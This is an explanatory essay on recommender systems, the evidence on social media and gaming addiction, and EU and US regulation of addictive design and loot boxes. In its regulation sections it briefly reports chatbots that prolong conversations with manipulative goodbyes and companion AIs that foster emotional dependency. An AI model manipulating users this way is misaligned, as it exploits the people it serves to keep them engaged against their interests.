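*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) says most recommenders optimize some form of engagement at their core but also use many other signals. Writers who have worked in and studied large platforms argue in Lawfare that a company that wants to last must also think about whether people enjoy its service. Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, quoted in Social Media Today, warns that ranking can surface the "car crash we can't look away from". Pinterest surveys users in its app and uses quality labels that people assign by hand, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*.

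This is a fair objection to any argument that treats a commercial feed as a pure engagement maximizer, and it suggests that at least some companies think engagement alone misleads them. In *Ranking content on signals other than user engagement*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed two co-authors of a paper based largely on a working session with representatives of seven platforms. The two see "much unrealized potential" in non-engagement signals. Their paper reports that platforms can keep more users by adding quality measures and surveys about individual items to engagement ranking.

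Few users answer surveys, so a platform has to predict most of the answers, often from the same behaviour it was trying not to rely on. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) adds that people often can't explain their preferences, and recommends combining what they say with what they do, including how quickly they act.

Combining the signals requires someone to choose their weights. On average in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the ideal-preference article loses 12 percentage points in clicks and gains 0.71 points on the "better off" scale. It therefore ranks first only if the platform values one point on that scale at more than about 17 percentage points of clicks.

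### Inferring value from return visits

Researchers at Meta have proposed a way to learn what users value without asking them. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use the psychologists' labels System 1 for fast, impulsive decisions and System 2 for slow, deliberate ones. They assume that both impulse and value bring people back to an app, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. A user's rate of visits at time $t$ is

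$$\lambda(t)=\mu+\sum_{t'<t}\Big[a_{t'}\beta_1e^{-\beta_1(t-t')}+b_{t'}\beta_2e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\Big],\qquad \beta_1>\beta_2.$$

Here $\mu$ is her usual visit rate, and each earlier session, at time $t'$, temporarily raises her rate above it. The session directly triggers $a_{t'}$ further visits on average through impulse and $b_{t'}$ through value. These two numbers depend on how well the content matched her impulsive tastes and her considered ones, which the system represents as separate vectors.

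This example measures time in days and uses the decay rates from the paper's simulations, $\beta_1=4$ and $\beta_2=1$. A session of gossip clips has $a=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, and a session of cookery lessons has $a=0.1$ and $b=0.4$.

| Extra visits per day | Immediately | After half a day | After 1 day | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip clips | 1.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Cookery lessons | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

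Suppose a user's gossip and cookery sessions each directly trigger half a return visit on average, but the gossip brings her back within hours and the cookery over the next few days. A platform that only counted return visits would rate the sessions equally, but one that also used the timing of those visits could distinguish them. Once the system has estimated both her impulsive and her considered tastes, it can rank items by the considered ones alone.

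Agarwal and colleagues prove that both sets of tastes can be recovered from a large enough record of sessions and visits. In their simulations, ranking by estimated value gave users the highest possible value, while ranking by the two sets of tastes combined gave about half as much, even when the two sets conflicted slightly. Because the simulated user followed the model's assumptions exactly, the simulations show only that the method works if those assumptions hold.

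Some of the method's assumptions are hard to meet. The content of a session must not depend on when the user visited before, but a live recommender keeps learning from her visits. The method also needs a lot of data. One test used 1,024 batches of 1,000 sessions from a single simulated user, and a real person who opened the app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many. The researchers suggest pooling data from similar users.

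The method fails when impulse and value fade at the same rate, and it could mislead if impulse lasts longer. It separates a fast influence from a slow one, and Agarwal and colleagues assume the slow one is value. In incentive sensitization, the pull of a cue can persist for years without any enjoyment. The system would count such a pull as considered taste and recommend more of whatever produced it. The researchers say they don't model long-term addiction, but they expect return visits to be a better guide than clicks for users as a whole.

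Return visits may partly vindicate engagement ranking. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in platforms' experiments, people with engagement-ranked feeds consistently return at substantially higher rates over the long run than people with chronological feeds. This is hard to explain if ranked feeds offer only short-lived temptation. It is weaker evidence that people endorse their use, because habit and fear of missing out also bring them back. Most of the TikTok users in Bursztyn and colleagues' study were still on the app even though they would have paid for everyone to leave it.

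## Is technology addiction a real and sizable harm?

"Technology addiction" combines four claims: that some people lose control of their use and suffer for it, that these people have a clinical addiction, that the problem is common, and that product design causes it. A boy who games all night and has stopped going to school shows that losing control can do serious harm, but his case doesn't establish whether he has a clinical addiction, how many others are like him, or whether the game or something else in his life caused the problem.

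The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of app use doesn't answer these questions either, because someone can spend an unwanted half hour on Instagram every evening and still do well at work and at home.

### Losing control and being harmed

The World Health Organization (WHO) recognizes gaming disorder in ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing or plays more despite negative consequences. The pattern must also significantly impair family life, education, work or another important area of functioning, normally for at least 12 months, so long hours of gaming alone are not enough for a diagnosis.

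WHO added the category of gaming disorder after clinics in many parts of the world had set up treatment programmes. People's need for treatment is good evidence that they are suffering, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 reviews of adolescents and young adults. Problematic gaming was associated with poor sleep and worse physical and mental health, and cognitive behavioural therapy had the best evidence of any treatment. Starting young and having controlling parents were risk factors for problematic gaming, but so was poor mental health, so some of the mental health problems may have come before the gaming. The researchers rate the certainty of the evidence as low to moderate.

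It is also unclear how long the problems last. One of the reviews found that symptoms were often unstable over time. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* describes a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary, and criticizes the field's lack of rigorous data on impairment over time. A temporary problem can still make a teenager lose a year of school. The claim that a minority of gamers lose control and are seriously harmed seems well supported. The same claim is plausible for social media, but the evidence is weaker because most of it comes from short questionnaires.

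### Diagnoses and checklists

The American Psychiatric Association has been more cautious than the WHO. Since 2013 its manual, the DSM-5, has listed internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study. Neither the DSM-5 nor the WHO's manual recognizes social media addiction, as *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* points out.

Researchers often measure social media addiction with versions of the Bergen scale, which has six questions about how often someone thinks about the app (salience), uses it to improve their mood (mood modification), needs more and more of it (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal), lets it damage other parts of their life (conflict) and fails to cut down (relapse). In *Maladaptive personality traits and their relations with online behavior*, a 2026 study of Instagram, people answered each question from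 1, "very rarely", to 5, "very often". *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic* counted a total of 24 or more out of 30 as addictive behaviour.

| | ICD-11 gaming disorder | DSM-5 internet gaming disorder | Bergen scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Impaired control; gaming takes priority over other activities; continuing despite harm | Preoccupation; withdrawal; tolerance; failed attempts to cut down; loss of other interests; continuing despite problems; deceiving others; escaping a bad mood; risking or losing a relationship, job or education | Salience; mood modification; tolerance; withdrawal; conflict; relapse |
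| How many count | All three | Five of the nine | Depends on the study |
| Must it impair the person's life? | Yes | Yes, or cause significant distress | No separate requirement |
| Status | Recognized diagnosis | For further study | Research questionnaire |

The DSM-5 diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, which allows 256 different combinations, and two patients with the diagnosis might share only one symptom. Nagata and colleagues reply that many other psychiatric diagnoses have the same feature.

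A more serious objection is that the checklists turn ordinary enthusiasm into illness. In *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?*, Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) argued that researchers were creating new addictions by repeating the same steps: picking a popular activity, assuming that it could be addictive, adapting the criteria for drug addiction to it, and looking for people who scored highly. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* reports that critics blame this approach for dozens of "new" behavioural addictions. Loscalzo, Giannini and Rice (2022) discuss one of them, an addiction to studying, in *Obsessive-Compulsive Related Disorders*.

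A keen chess player may think about chess all day, play to cheer herself up, and want more of it every year. She would score highly on salience, mood modification and tolerance even if nothing were wrong with her. According to the study that used the cut-off of 24, a higher score can mean a more positive attitude towards Instagram as well as a higher risk of addiction. If so, the score can't distinguish people who love the app from people it is hurting.

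In *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire*, Satchell, Fido and colleagues parodied social media addiction scales by rewording their questions to ask about spending time with friends. The usual scoring methods classified 69% of the 807 participants as addicted to their friends.

Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues (2017) proposed a stricter definition in *How can we conceptualize behavioural addiction without pathologizing common behaviours?* The behaviour has to persist and cause serious impairment or distress. *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* lists four exclusions for such a definition. A behaviour isn't an addiction if an underlying disorder explains it, the person wilfully chooses it, it is intense but does no real harm, or it is a way of coping.

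Defenders of the diagnosis reply that the impairment requirement already filters out false cases. The chess player and the friend enthusiasts would not meet it. Nagata and colleagues add that talk of moral panic can understate how badly some people are affected. The impairment requirement is a good defence of ICD-11, but not of a questionnaire that lacks one. The Bergen scale's question about conflict covers damage, yet someone can score 24 with a 4 on every question, or with a 1 on conflict and 5, 5, 5, 4 and 4 on the others.

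The exclusion for coping seems too strict. Many people with alcohol addiction began drinking to cope with anxiety, and we still consider them addicted. Nagata and colleagues similarly reply that coping behaviours can develop into disorders of their own. But they also report that gamers both with and without the disorder say they play to escape bad feelings, so this symptom does little to distinguish the two groups.

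Whether these people have an addiction therefore depends on the activity. Gaming disorder is a defensible diagnosis for people with lasting impairment, although researchers still dispute whether addiction is the right model for it. Social media addiction hasn't been established clinically, because there is no agreed diagnosis, the questionnaires were modelled on drug addiction, and studies of abstinence have found little sign of lasting withdrawal in ordinary users.

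### How common it is

In November 2026, a commission of experts convened by *The Lancet Psychiatry* estimated that over 10% of the world's population engages in problematic internet use (Wilkins, 2026, *Major Study Finds That the Internet, With All Its Intentionally Addictive Features*). *ネット依存は設計上の問題。無限スクロールや自動再生がやめられない原因に* (2026), from the Japanese site カラパイア, presents this figure as the share of people who may be dependent on the internet, but adds that estimates vary greatly with definition, method and region.

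The commission's category is broader than addiction. The German report *Lancet-Kommission fordert Regeln gegen digitale Suchtfallen* (2026) describes it as people who use digital technology problematically or are even dependent on it. ABC Color's *Expertos piden abordar el uso problemático de internet* (2026) lists gambling, pornography, online shopping and compulsive searching for health information alongside social media. If five problems each affected a different 2% of people, the total would be 10%, even though none of the five was common. The commission's figure is therefore weak evidence of how many people are addicted to a feed.

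José César Perales, a psychologist at the University of Granada, criticizes the whole category of problematic internet use in SMC España's *Una comisión pide que el uso problemático de internet se considere un problema* (2026). He compares it to "problematic use of the urban environment", since the internet is a place where people do countless different things. Gambling disorder is a disorder online or off, and he fears that grouping it with milder problems will make it look trivial. He also says that the commission left out prominent sceptics and reviewed the evidence selectively. These complaints are a reason not to treat the 10% figure as a settled consensus, though they don't show that it is wrong. *Management of Behavioral Addictions via Artificial Intelligence based Digital Technologies* (Eken, Solak and colleagues, 2026) puts the worldwide prevalence of problematic internet use at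 6–7%.

Estimates for social media vary even more. According to *Social media addiction*, a meta-analysis by Cheng and colleagues found rates from 0 to 82%, with averages of 5%, 13% and 25% depending on how strictly researchers classified people as addicted. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction*, a 2026 paper, cites a rate of about 24%, and its introduction doesn't mention the lower averages.

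| What researchers counted | Main estimate | How much it varies |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming disorder, worldwide (Nagata and colleagues) | 3.05% | 1.96% in studies with stricter sampling, with a margin from 0.19% to 17.12% |
| Internet gaming disorder, young adults (Nagata and colleagues) | 6.1% | 0 to 63% across studies |
| Internet gaming disorder, Chinese adolescents (Nagata and colleagues) | 10% | 17% among boys |
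| Social media addiction (*Social media addiction*) | 5%, 13% or 25% | 0 to 82% across studies |
| Problematic internet use, worldwide (Eken and colleagues) | 6–7% | Higher among adolescents and young adults |

Part of the variation comes from differences in the samples. In the young adult studies, rates were higher in samples made up only of gamers and lower in larger samples. Fewer than a tenth of the samples came from studies rated high in quality.

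Screening errors can also inflate the figures when a disorder is rare, even if the questionnaire is fairly accurate. Suppose 2% of people have a disorder, and a questionnaire detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 1.8% of the population correctly and 4.9% wrongly. A survey would then report a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, and almost three quarters of the people it counted would not have the disorder.

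Estimates of how many people are addicted fall sharply when surveys ask about distress. *Internet Gaming Disorder* (Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama, 2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 people in four countries using the DSM-5 criteria and concluded that between 0.3% and 1.0% of the general population might qualify for a diagnosis.

People may think they are addicted when they show few symptoms. *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (Nature Asia, 2025) describes Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood's survey of 380 American Instagram users. In the survey, 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that suggested a risk of addiction. That 2% is about eight people, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. The average participant was 44, so the result is a poor guide to teenagers.

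Anderson and Wood suspect that the news media encourage the label. They found 4,383 American articles that mentioned "social media addiction" and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a further study of 824 users, people prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it, and blamed both themselves and the platform more. The label is therefore harmful if most heavy users have a habit, which they could weaken by changing their cues and routines. But someone who says she is addicted to Instagram may only mean that she uses it more than she would like, and research on time limits suggests that this is often true.

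A serious disorder probably affects a few percent of users at most, and claims of one in four depend on lenient questionnaires. Even so, 2% of a billion users is still 20 million people.

### What happens to well-being

Experiments in which people give up a platform measure its average effect on them, whether or not anyone is addicted. For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations.

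A much larger trial by Allcott and another team, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), covered over 35,000 people before the 2020 election. It compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for one. The six-week group scored better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram.

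These effects are small. With a difference of 0.06, a random person from the group that quit for longer would be happier than a random person from the other group slightly less than 52% of the time. Participants also knew whether they had quit, so those who expected to feel better may have reported feeling better because of that expectation.

But a small average effect can include a large harm to a few users. If quitting improved the lives of 5% of users by 1.2 standard deviations and did nothing for the rest, the average improvement would also be 0.06 standard deviations. The 2020 trial may have left out some of the people whom quitting would affect most, because it included only those willing to deactivate their accounts for less than $102.

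Surveys of adolescents also find small associations. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019), Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on 355,358 young people in the many ways that a reasonable researcher might have chosen. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. In *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction* (2019), they and Tobias Dienlin followed British adolescents from year to year. Changes in a teenager's social media use were at best weakly related to changes in life satisfaction, and the influence seemed to run in both directions.

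Researchers have had better data on games. *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being* (Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues, 2022) combined publishers' records of play with surveys of 38,935 players over six weeks, and found little or no effect of playing time on well-being in either direction. This counts against the idea that long hours are generally harmful, but an average over ordinary players is weak evidence about the few with a disorder.

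### The dispute over teenagers

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media caused much of the rise in adolescent depression and self-harm since the early 2010s. The rise began at about the same time in several English-speaking countries and was steepest among girls, who use social media more than boys. He objects that Orben and Przybylski's 0.4% estimate combines social media with television and other screens, and girls with boys. He puts the correlation for girls and social media alone at around 0.15 to 0.20, which would explain 2% to 4% of the variation.

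His more important argument is that the harm falls on whole groups. Once most of a class has moved its social life onto phones, a girl who stays off them is alone, and one who quits for a month still has no one to spend her afternoons with. An experiment that removes one person at a time can't restore the time with friends that she missed growing up, so it will underestimate how much social media has harmed her. The American students who would pay for everyone to leave TikTok, but wanted money to leave by themselves, fit this argument well.

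In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of the book, Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied that researchers have looked hard for large effects, but some studies found no effect and others found small ones. Most of the data are correlational. Studies that follow young people over time tend to suggest that those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or use it differently. She points to other causes of distress, such as poverty, violence and discrimination, and worries that blaming phones will draw attention and money away from them.

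Przybylski mainly argues that strong claims should wait for the companies' own usage records, which would answer the question better than surveys do. Self-reported screen time is inaccurate, and a flexible analysis of a huge survey can support almost any conclusion. Orben puts more weight on differences between ages. *Windows of developmental sensitivity to social media* (2022), which she wrote with Przybylski and others, found that heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls aged 11 to 13, boys aged 14 and 15, and both at around 19. An average over all adolescents would dilute an effect that is limited to a couple of years.

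Haidt is right that trials on individuals miss effects on groups, but this shows only that the harm could be larger than the trials suggest. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) does study whole groups, using the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004 onwards. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. This is real evidence of collective harm, but the effect is about as small as that of deactivation. However, college students in the 2000s were older than the girls Haidt worries about and didn't have Facebook on their phones.

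Some experimental evidence on children comes from Denmark, where Schmidt-Persson, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) asked entire families to hand over their smartphones and cut their leisure screen time to three hours a week or less. After two weeks, the children's emotional and behavioural difficulties had fallen by about half a standard deviation relative to other families (*Screen Media Use and Mental Health of Children and Adolescents*). This is several times the effect found in adults. But the trial had only 89 families, the parents knew which group they were in, the children gave up far more than social media, and their friends outside the family kept their phones.

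Social media's small average harm to adults is fairly well established, but a large harm to some adolescents is possible and unproven. A convincing test would randomly assign some whole year groups to go without social media for at least a school year, and would measure sleep, friendships and school attendance as well as mood. It would need enough heavy users to analyse them separately.

### Whether design is to blame

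The *Lancet Psychiatry* commission holds companies responsible. Wilkins reports that it blames endless feeds, targeted recommendations, notifications and autoplaying short videos. In March 2026 a US jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026, *Addictive design on online platforms*), but the verdict doesn't measure how much impairment design causes across all users.

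*Addictive online design* (2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, words the claim more carefully. It treats the business model, the design features, the psychological mechanisms and the effects on users as separate subjects. It describes problematic use as something that "might result" from addictive design, calls the risks to well-being potential, and includes gaps and points of debate among its findings.

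Separating these links is useful because the evidence for some is stronger than for others. Companies clearly gain from longer use, and experiments show that design can lengthen it. People stay longer when a chatbot says it has one more thing to tell them, and use platforms less when toxic posts are hidden. None of these experiments measured whether anyone lost control of their life. Another problem for the claim is that early Facebook worsened students' mental health even though, for most of the period studied, it had no ranked feed, autoplay or infinite scroll. Braghieri and colleagues think students were comparing themselves unfavourably with others, which could happen on a platform without any of the features the commission blames.

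The risk factors for problematic gaming, such as depression, bullying and family trouble, suggest that much of the explanation lies in users' lives. Designers may still share responsibility, since a feature can do most of its damage to people who were already vulnerable. A feature that makes everyone's use slightly more compulsive can also create many new cases. Suppose compulsive use of an app follows a bell curve, and the 2.3% of users more than two standard deviations above average are impaired. If a new feature shifts everyone up by a fifth of a standard deviation, the impaired share rises to 3.6%, an increase of more than half, although the typical user would hardly notice the change.

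There is therefore good evidence that design increases use. It may plausibly increase impairment too, but there is little direct evidence of this, and nothing described here shows that design is the main cause. A platform could test whether it contributes by switching off autoplay, notifications or personalized recommendations for a random half of its users for several months, then asking the heaviest users in both halves about their sleep, work and relationships. If the two groups differed only in viewing time, the design would be wasting users' time but not causing impairment.

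## Regulating autoplay, infinite scroll and loot boxes

Consumer law mainly protects people from deception, but autoplay doesn't deceive viewers, who can see that another episode is about to start and can stop it. Lawmakers who want to restrict autoplay therefore need another objection, and those in Europe and the United States have chosen different ones.

### Addictive design and deceptive design

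The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) explains in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal blacklists ten deceptive designs, including fake notifications and deliberately complicated ways to refuse. Genuine notifications can also draw a user back to an app she had meant to leave alone. Article 17 covers features that need no deception, such as autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and engagement streaks, because they can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the term "addictive design" had never appeared in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. It now appears in this proposal and in the KIDS Act, a child-safety proposal from September 2026.

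Esposito and Maciel Cathoud Ferreira (2025), in *Addictive Design as an Unfair Commercial Practice*, argue that the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices should already prohibit addictive interfaces as undue influence. One difficulty is that the directive protects "transactional decisions", which people usually take to mean purchases, and watching another free video costs no money. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, write that the proposed Digital Fairness Act removes this difficulty because its text explicitly makes continuing to use a service a transactional decision.

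The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, rejects the whole category. It argues that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder, that the Commission cites no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that a test of "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television. The first two points are strong objections to the word "addictive" but weaker objections to an off switch, because people can want help with use that falls far short of a disorder, as did many of the participants who set time limits in Allcott and colleagues' study.

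The point about books shows a gap in the definition, since a good thriller also keeps people up too late. EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), a position paper from a network of digital-rights groups, proposes a narrower test, which would presume a design unfair if it removes the cues that help people stop or uses emotional profiling. A thriller would pass because it has chapter breaks and doesn't profile its reader.

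Laws in New York and California define an "addictive feed", roughly, as one that selects or ranks users' posts using information about the user or the user's device. They don't require proof that the feed is addictive in practice, so a personalized feed counts even if users find it dull. The definition doesn't cover an endless feed that orders posts by when they were posted.

The features in these laws supposedly work through different psychological processes, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

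| Feature | How it is said to prolong use | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | It removes the moment of decision between videos, so impulse or habit carries the viewer on | Fairly well: switching it off shortens viewing |
| Infinite scroll | It removes the end of the page as a stopping point, and good posts arrive unpredictably | Partly: no study described here shows that feeds hold back good posts |
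| Streaks | Missing one day destroys a count that took weeks to build | Fairly well: a broken streak discourages people from continuing |
| Notifications | They act as cues that trigger "wanting" or a habit | Plausible, but few tests separate cues from useful reminders |
| Paid random rewards | They follow a variable-ratio schedule whose odds the seller sets | Closely, though the link to later gambling remains disputed |
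| AI that simulates a relationship | It builds attachment and makes leaving awkward | Partly: manipulative goodbyes prolong chats, but harm over months is uncertain |

*On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2023) reports a series of experiments in which people were less likely to continue an activity when a log showed them a broken streak than when it showed an intact one, even if they had done equally well. A streak can serve a goal the user endorses, such as practising Spanish, or replace one by keeping her sending messages she doesn't care about.

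### The cases against TikTok and Meta

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which already applies, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" their services create, including risks to physical and mental well-being. It doesn't mention addictive design by name. However, Recital 83 refers to interface design that "may stimulate behavioural addictions", as DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026) points out. Recitals guide how the law is interpreted but don't create duties.

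On 6 February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA. It objected to the app's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalized recommendations, and said TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced their risks. Verfassungsblog (2026) gives the legal basis as Article 34. The Commission said that constantly rewarding users with new content could put them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, or about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them.

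The Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta in July 2026, then a further preliminary finding against TikTok on 6 November, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). This time its concern was that the "For You" feed repeatedly shows young people and vulnerable adults content that can harm their mental health. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, says the finding closely matches research by Amnesty International, which documented how the feed can lead children who engage with mental health videos to depressive and suicidal content.

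All these findings were preliminary when the Commission issued them. A company can inspect the evidence and reply before the Commission decides whether to fine it, accept binding commitments or close the case. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach even the first finding on addictive design. The DSA's broad wording lets the Commission consider a whole app, including its recommender, but a regulator then has to investigate each app and show that its owner did too little.

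Children already have some extra protection. The DSA requires platforms accessible to minors to keep them safe, and in July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to comply (Galissaire, 2026, in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). The guidelines recommend switching off autoplay, streaks, read receipts and push notifications for children by default, according to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. They also recommend giving more weight to what children explicitly say they want than to how they behave. Milli and colleagues tested this distinction between stated wishes and engagement on Twitter.

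### Off switches and artificial friends

The Digital Fairness Act would let adults switch off features designed to encourage compulsive use. Petrov (2026) reports in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* that these include autoplay, infinite scroll, streaks and notifications that the user did nothing to trigger, and that the Commission could extend the list later. The off switch would also cover AI systems that simulate human relationships to encourage further interaction, according to Beijing Business Today's *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (2026).

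Under the proposed Digital Fairness Act, the Commission could investigate the largest cross-border infringements itself and fine a company up to 6% of its annual global turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In coordinated national cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act enters into force. The blog describes that as short for a law that requires companies to redesign interfaces across the consumer internet.

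The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, goes further for children who talk to chatbots. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), providers would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, their systems could not reuse information from a child's earlier conversations, except for safety. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all but the smallest would have to monitor them afterwards.

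The exception for safety is sensible, because a chatbot that forgets a child's suicidal thoughts overnight could miss a crisis the next day. The main test is harder to apply, because a companion that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed him and invites him back may never send a message that anyone would call harmful. Measurement would also be difficult. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting rose with both warm and cold chatbots, and the same sadness can accompany a healthy friendship.

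The Addictive Design Act, a bill in the US Congress, takes a more mechanical approach. It would bar companies from offering minors chatbots with listed features, including typing bubbles, avatars, memory of personal details and conversations that can last more than two hours. IANS's *US bill targets addictive AI chatbots* (2026) reports civil penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected minor. Compliance with such a list is easy to check, but a chatbot with no avatar and no memory can still say it has one more thing to tell the user, the tactic that prolonged conversations most in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

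### Feeds and free speech in the United States

In 2019, Senator Josh Hawley proposed a federal ban on infinite scroll, autoplay and rewards for continued use, but Congress never passed it. States have since acted first, mainly to protect children.

New York's SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024, bars platforms from giving under-18s an addictive feed, or sending them notifications about one between midnight and 6 a.m., without a parent's consent. Each violation can cost a company up to $5,000. The restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalizes the rules, which her office proposed in September 2025.

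California passed a similar law, SB 976, in 2024. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged it as a restriction on speech. A district court blocked the limits on notifications but left the restriction on feeds in place. In September 2025, a federal appeals court also refused to block the feed restriction as a whole, because whether an algorithm expresses a message depends on the details of each platform. The appeals court blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default, but thought it too early to rule on a requirement to estimate users' ages, which the legislature had scheduled for January 2027. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own suits in November 2025.

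The main constitutional question is whether choosing posts for someone counts as speech by the platform. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it arranges posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It left open whether this also applies when an algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. A recommender that only predicts engagement might therefore have a weaker claim to protection than one that also promotes accurate or civil posts. If so, companies would have a legal reason to add editorial judgement, but they could add very little and otherwise keep maximizing engagement.

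Civil-liberties groups also object that a platform can't treat children differently without finding out who is a child. Age checks can take away adults' anonymity, and parental consent can cut a teenager off from information her parents disapprove of. These are serious drawbacks of laws that apply only to minors. A rule that gave every user an off switch, or disabled a feature for everyone by default, would avoid them.

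Lawsuits can challenge platform design without a new statute. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who had used their platforms since childhood, and the award came to $6 million. Beijing Business Today reported that she had spent up to 16 hours a day on social media as a teenager and had developed body dysmorphia and severe depression. Her lawyers focused on the platforms' design partly because Section 230, a federal law, generally protects companies from liability for what their users post. They also produced an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on the service.

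Google said it would appeal. The verdict decides only one person's case, and a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than not. The verdict also doesn't establish which feature harmed K.G.M. She blamed beauty filters and recommended content for her anxiety about her looks, so switching off autoplay might not have helped her. The $6 million is trivial for companies of this size, but many similar claims are pending. Four states, including California and Colorado, are seeking $1.4 trillion in penalties from Meta.

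### Loot boxes and the gap between law and practice

Loot boxes are easier to define than addictive feeds because the player pays for a random reward. Countries still disagree about whether loot boxes are gambling, which traditionally requires a prize of value.

| Place | Rule | Who may still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Since 2018 the gambling regulator has treated paid loot boxes as gambling, which requires a licence | In principle, nobody, unless the seller has a licence |
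| Netherlands | The regulator tried to penalize the publisher EA, but lost in 2022 | Anyone, in games like EA's |
| Brazil | Since March 2026, a ban in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them | Adults, in games for adults |
| Australia | Since September 2024, newly classified games with paid random items need at least an M rating, which advises against play under 15 | Anyone, because the rating is only advice |
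| UK industry principles | Companies promise to disclose loot boxes and their odds, and to require a parent's consent for under-18s | Anyone, with a parent's consent if under 18 |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | A ban for minors; published odds and an off switch for adults | Adults |

Belgium has the strictest rule on loot boxes. Its regulator declared them illegal, and some large publishers complied. EA stopped selling the currency for its football card packs there, and Nintendo withdrew two mobile games. But four years after the declaration, the legal scholar Leon Xiao checked the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium and found that 82 still sold random rewards (*Breaking Ban*, 2023). The regulator lacked the resources to pursue so many companies. The ban may have moved money from the publishers that obeyed it to those that didn't.

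The Dutch regulator imposed penalties of €10 million on EA because players could sell the contents of its card packs, but the country's highest administrative court annulled the penalties. It held that the packs were part of a larger football game, which is mainly a game of skill, so opening one was not a separate game of chance. The ruling doesn't settle whether the packs work psychologically like gambling, since players can respond to the odds in the same way whether or not the packs are part of a larger game.

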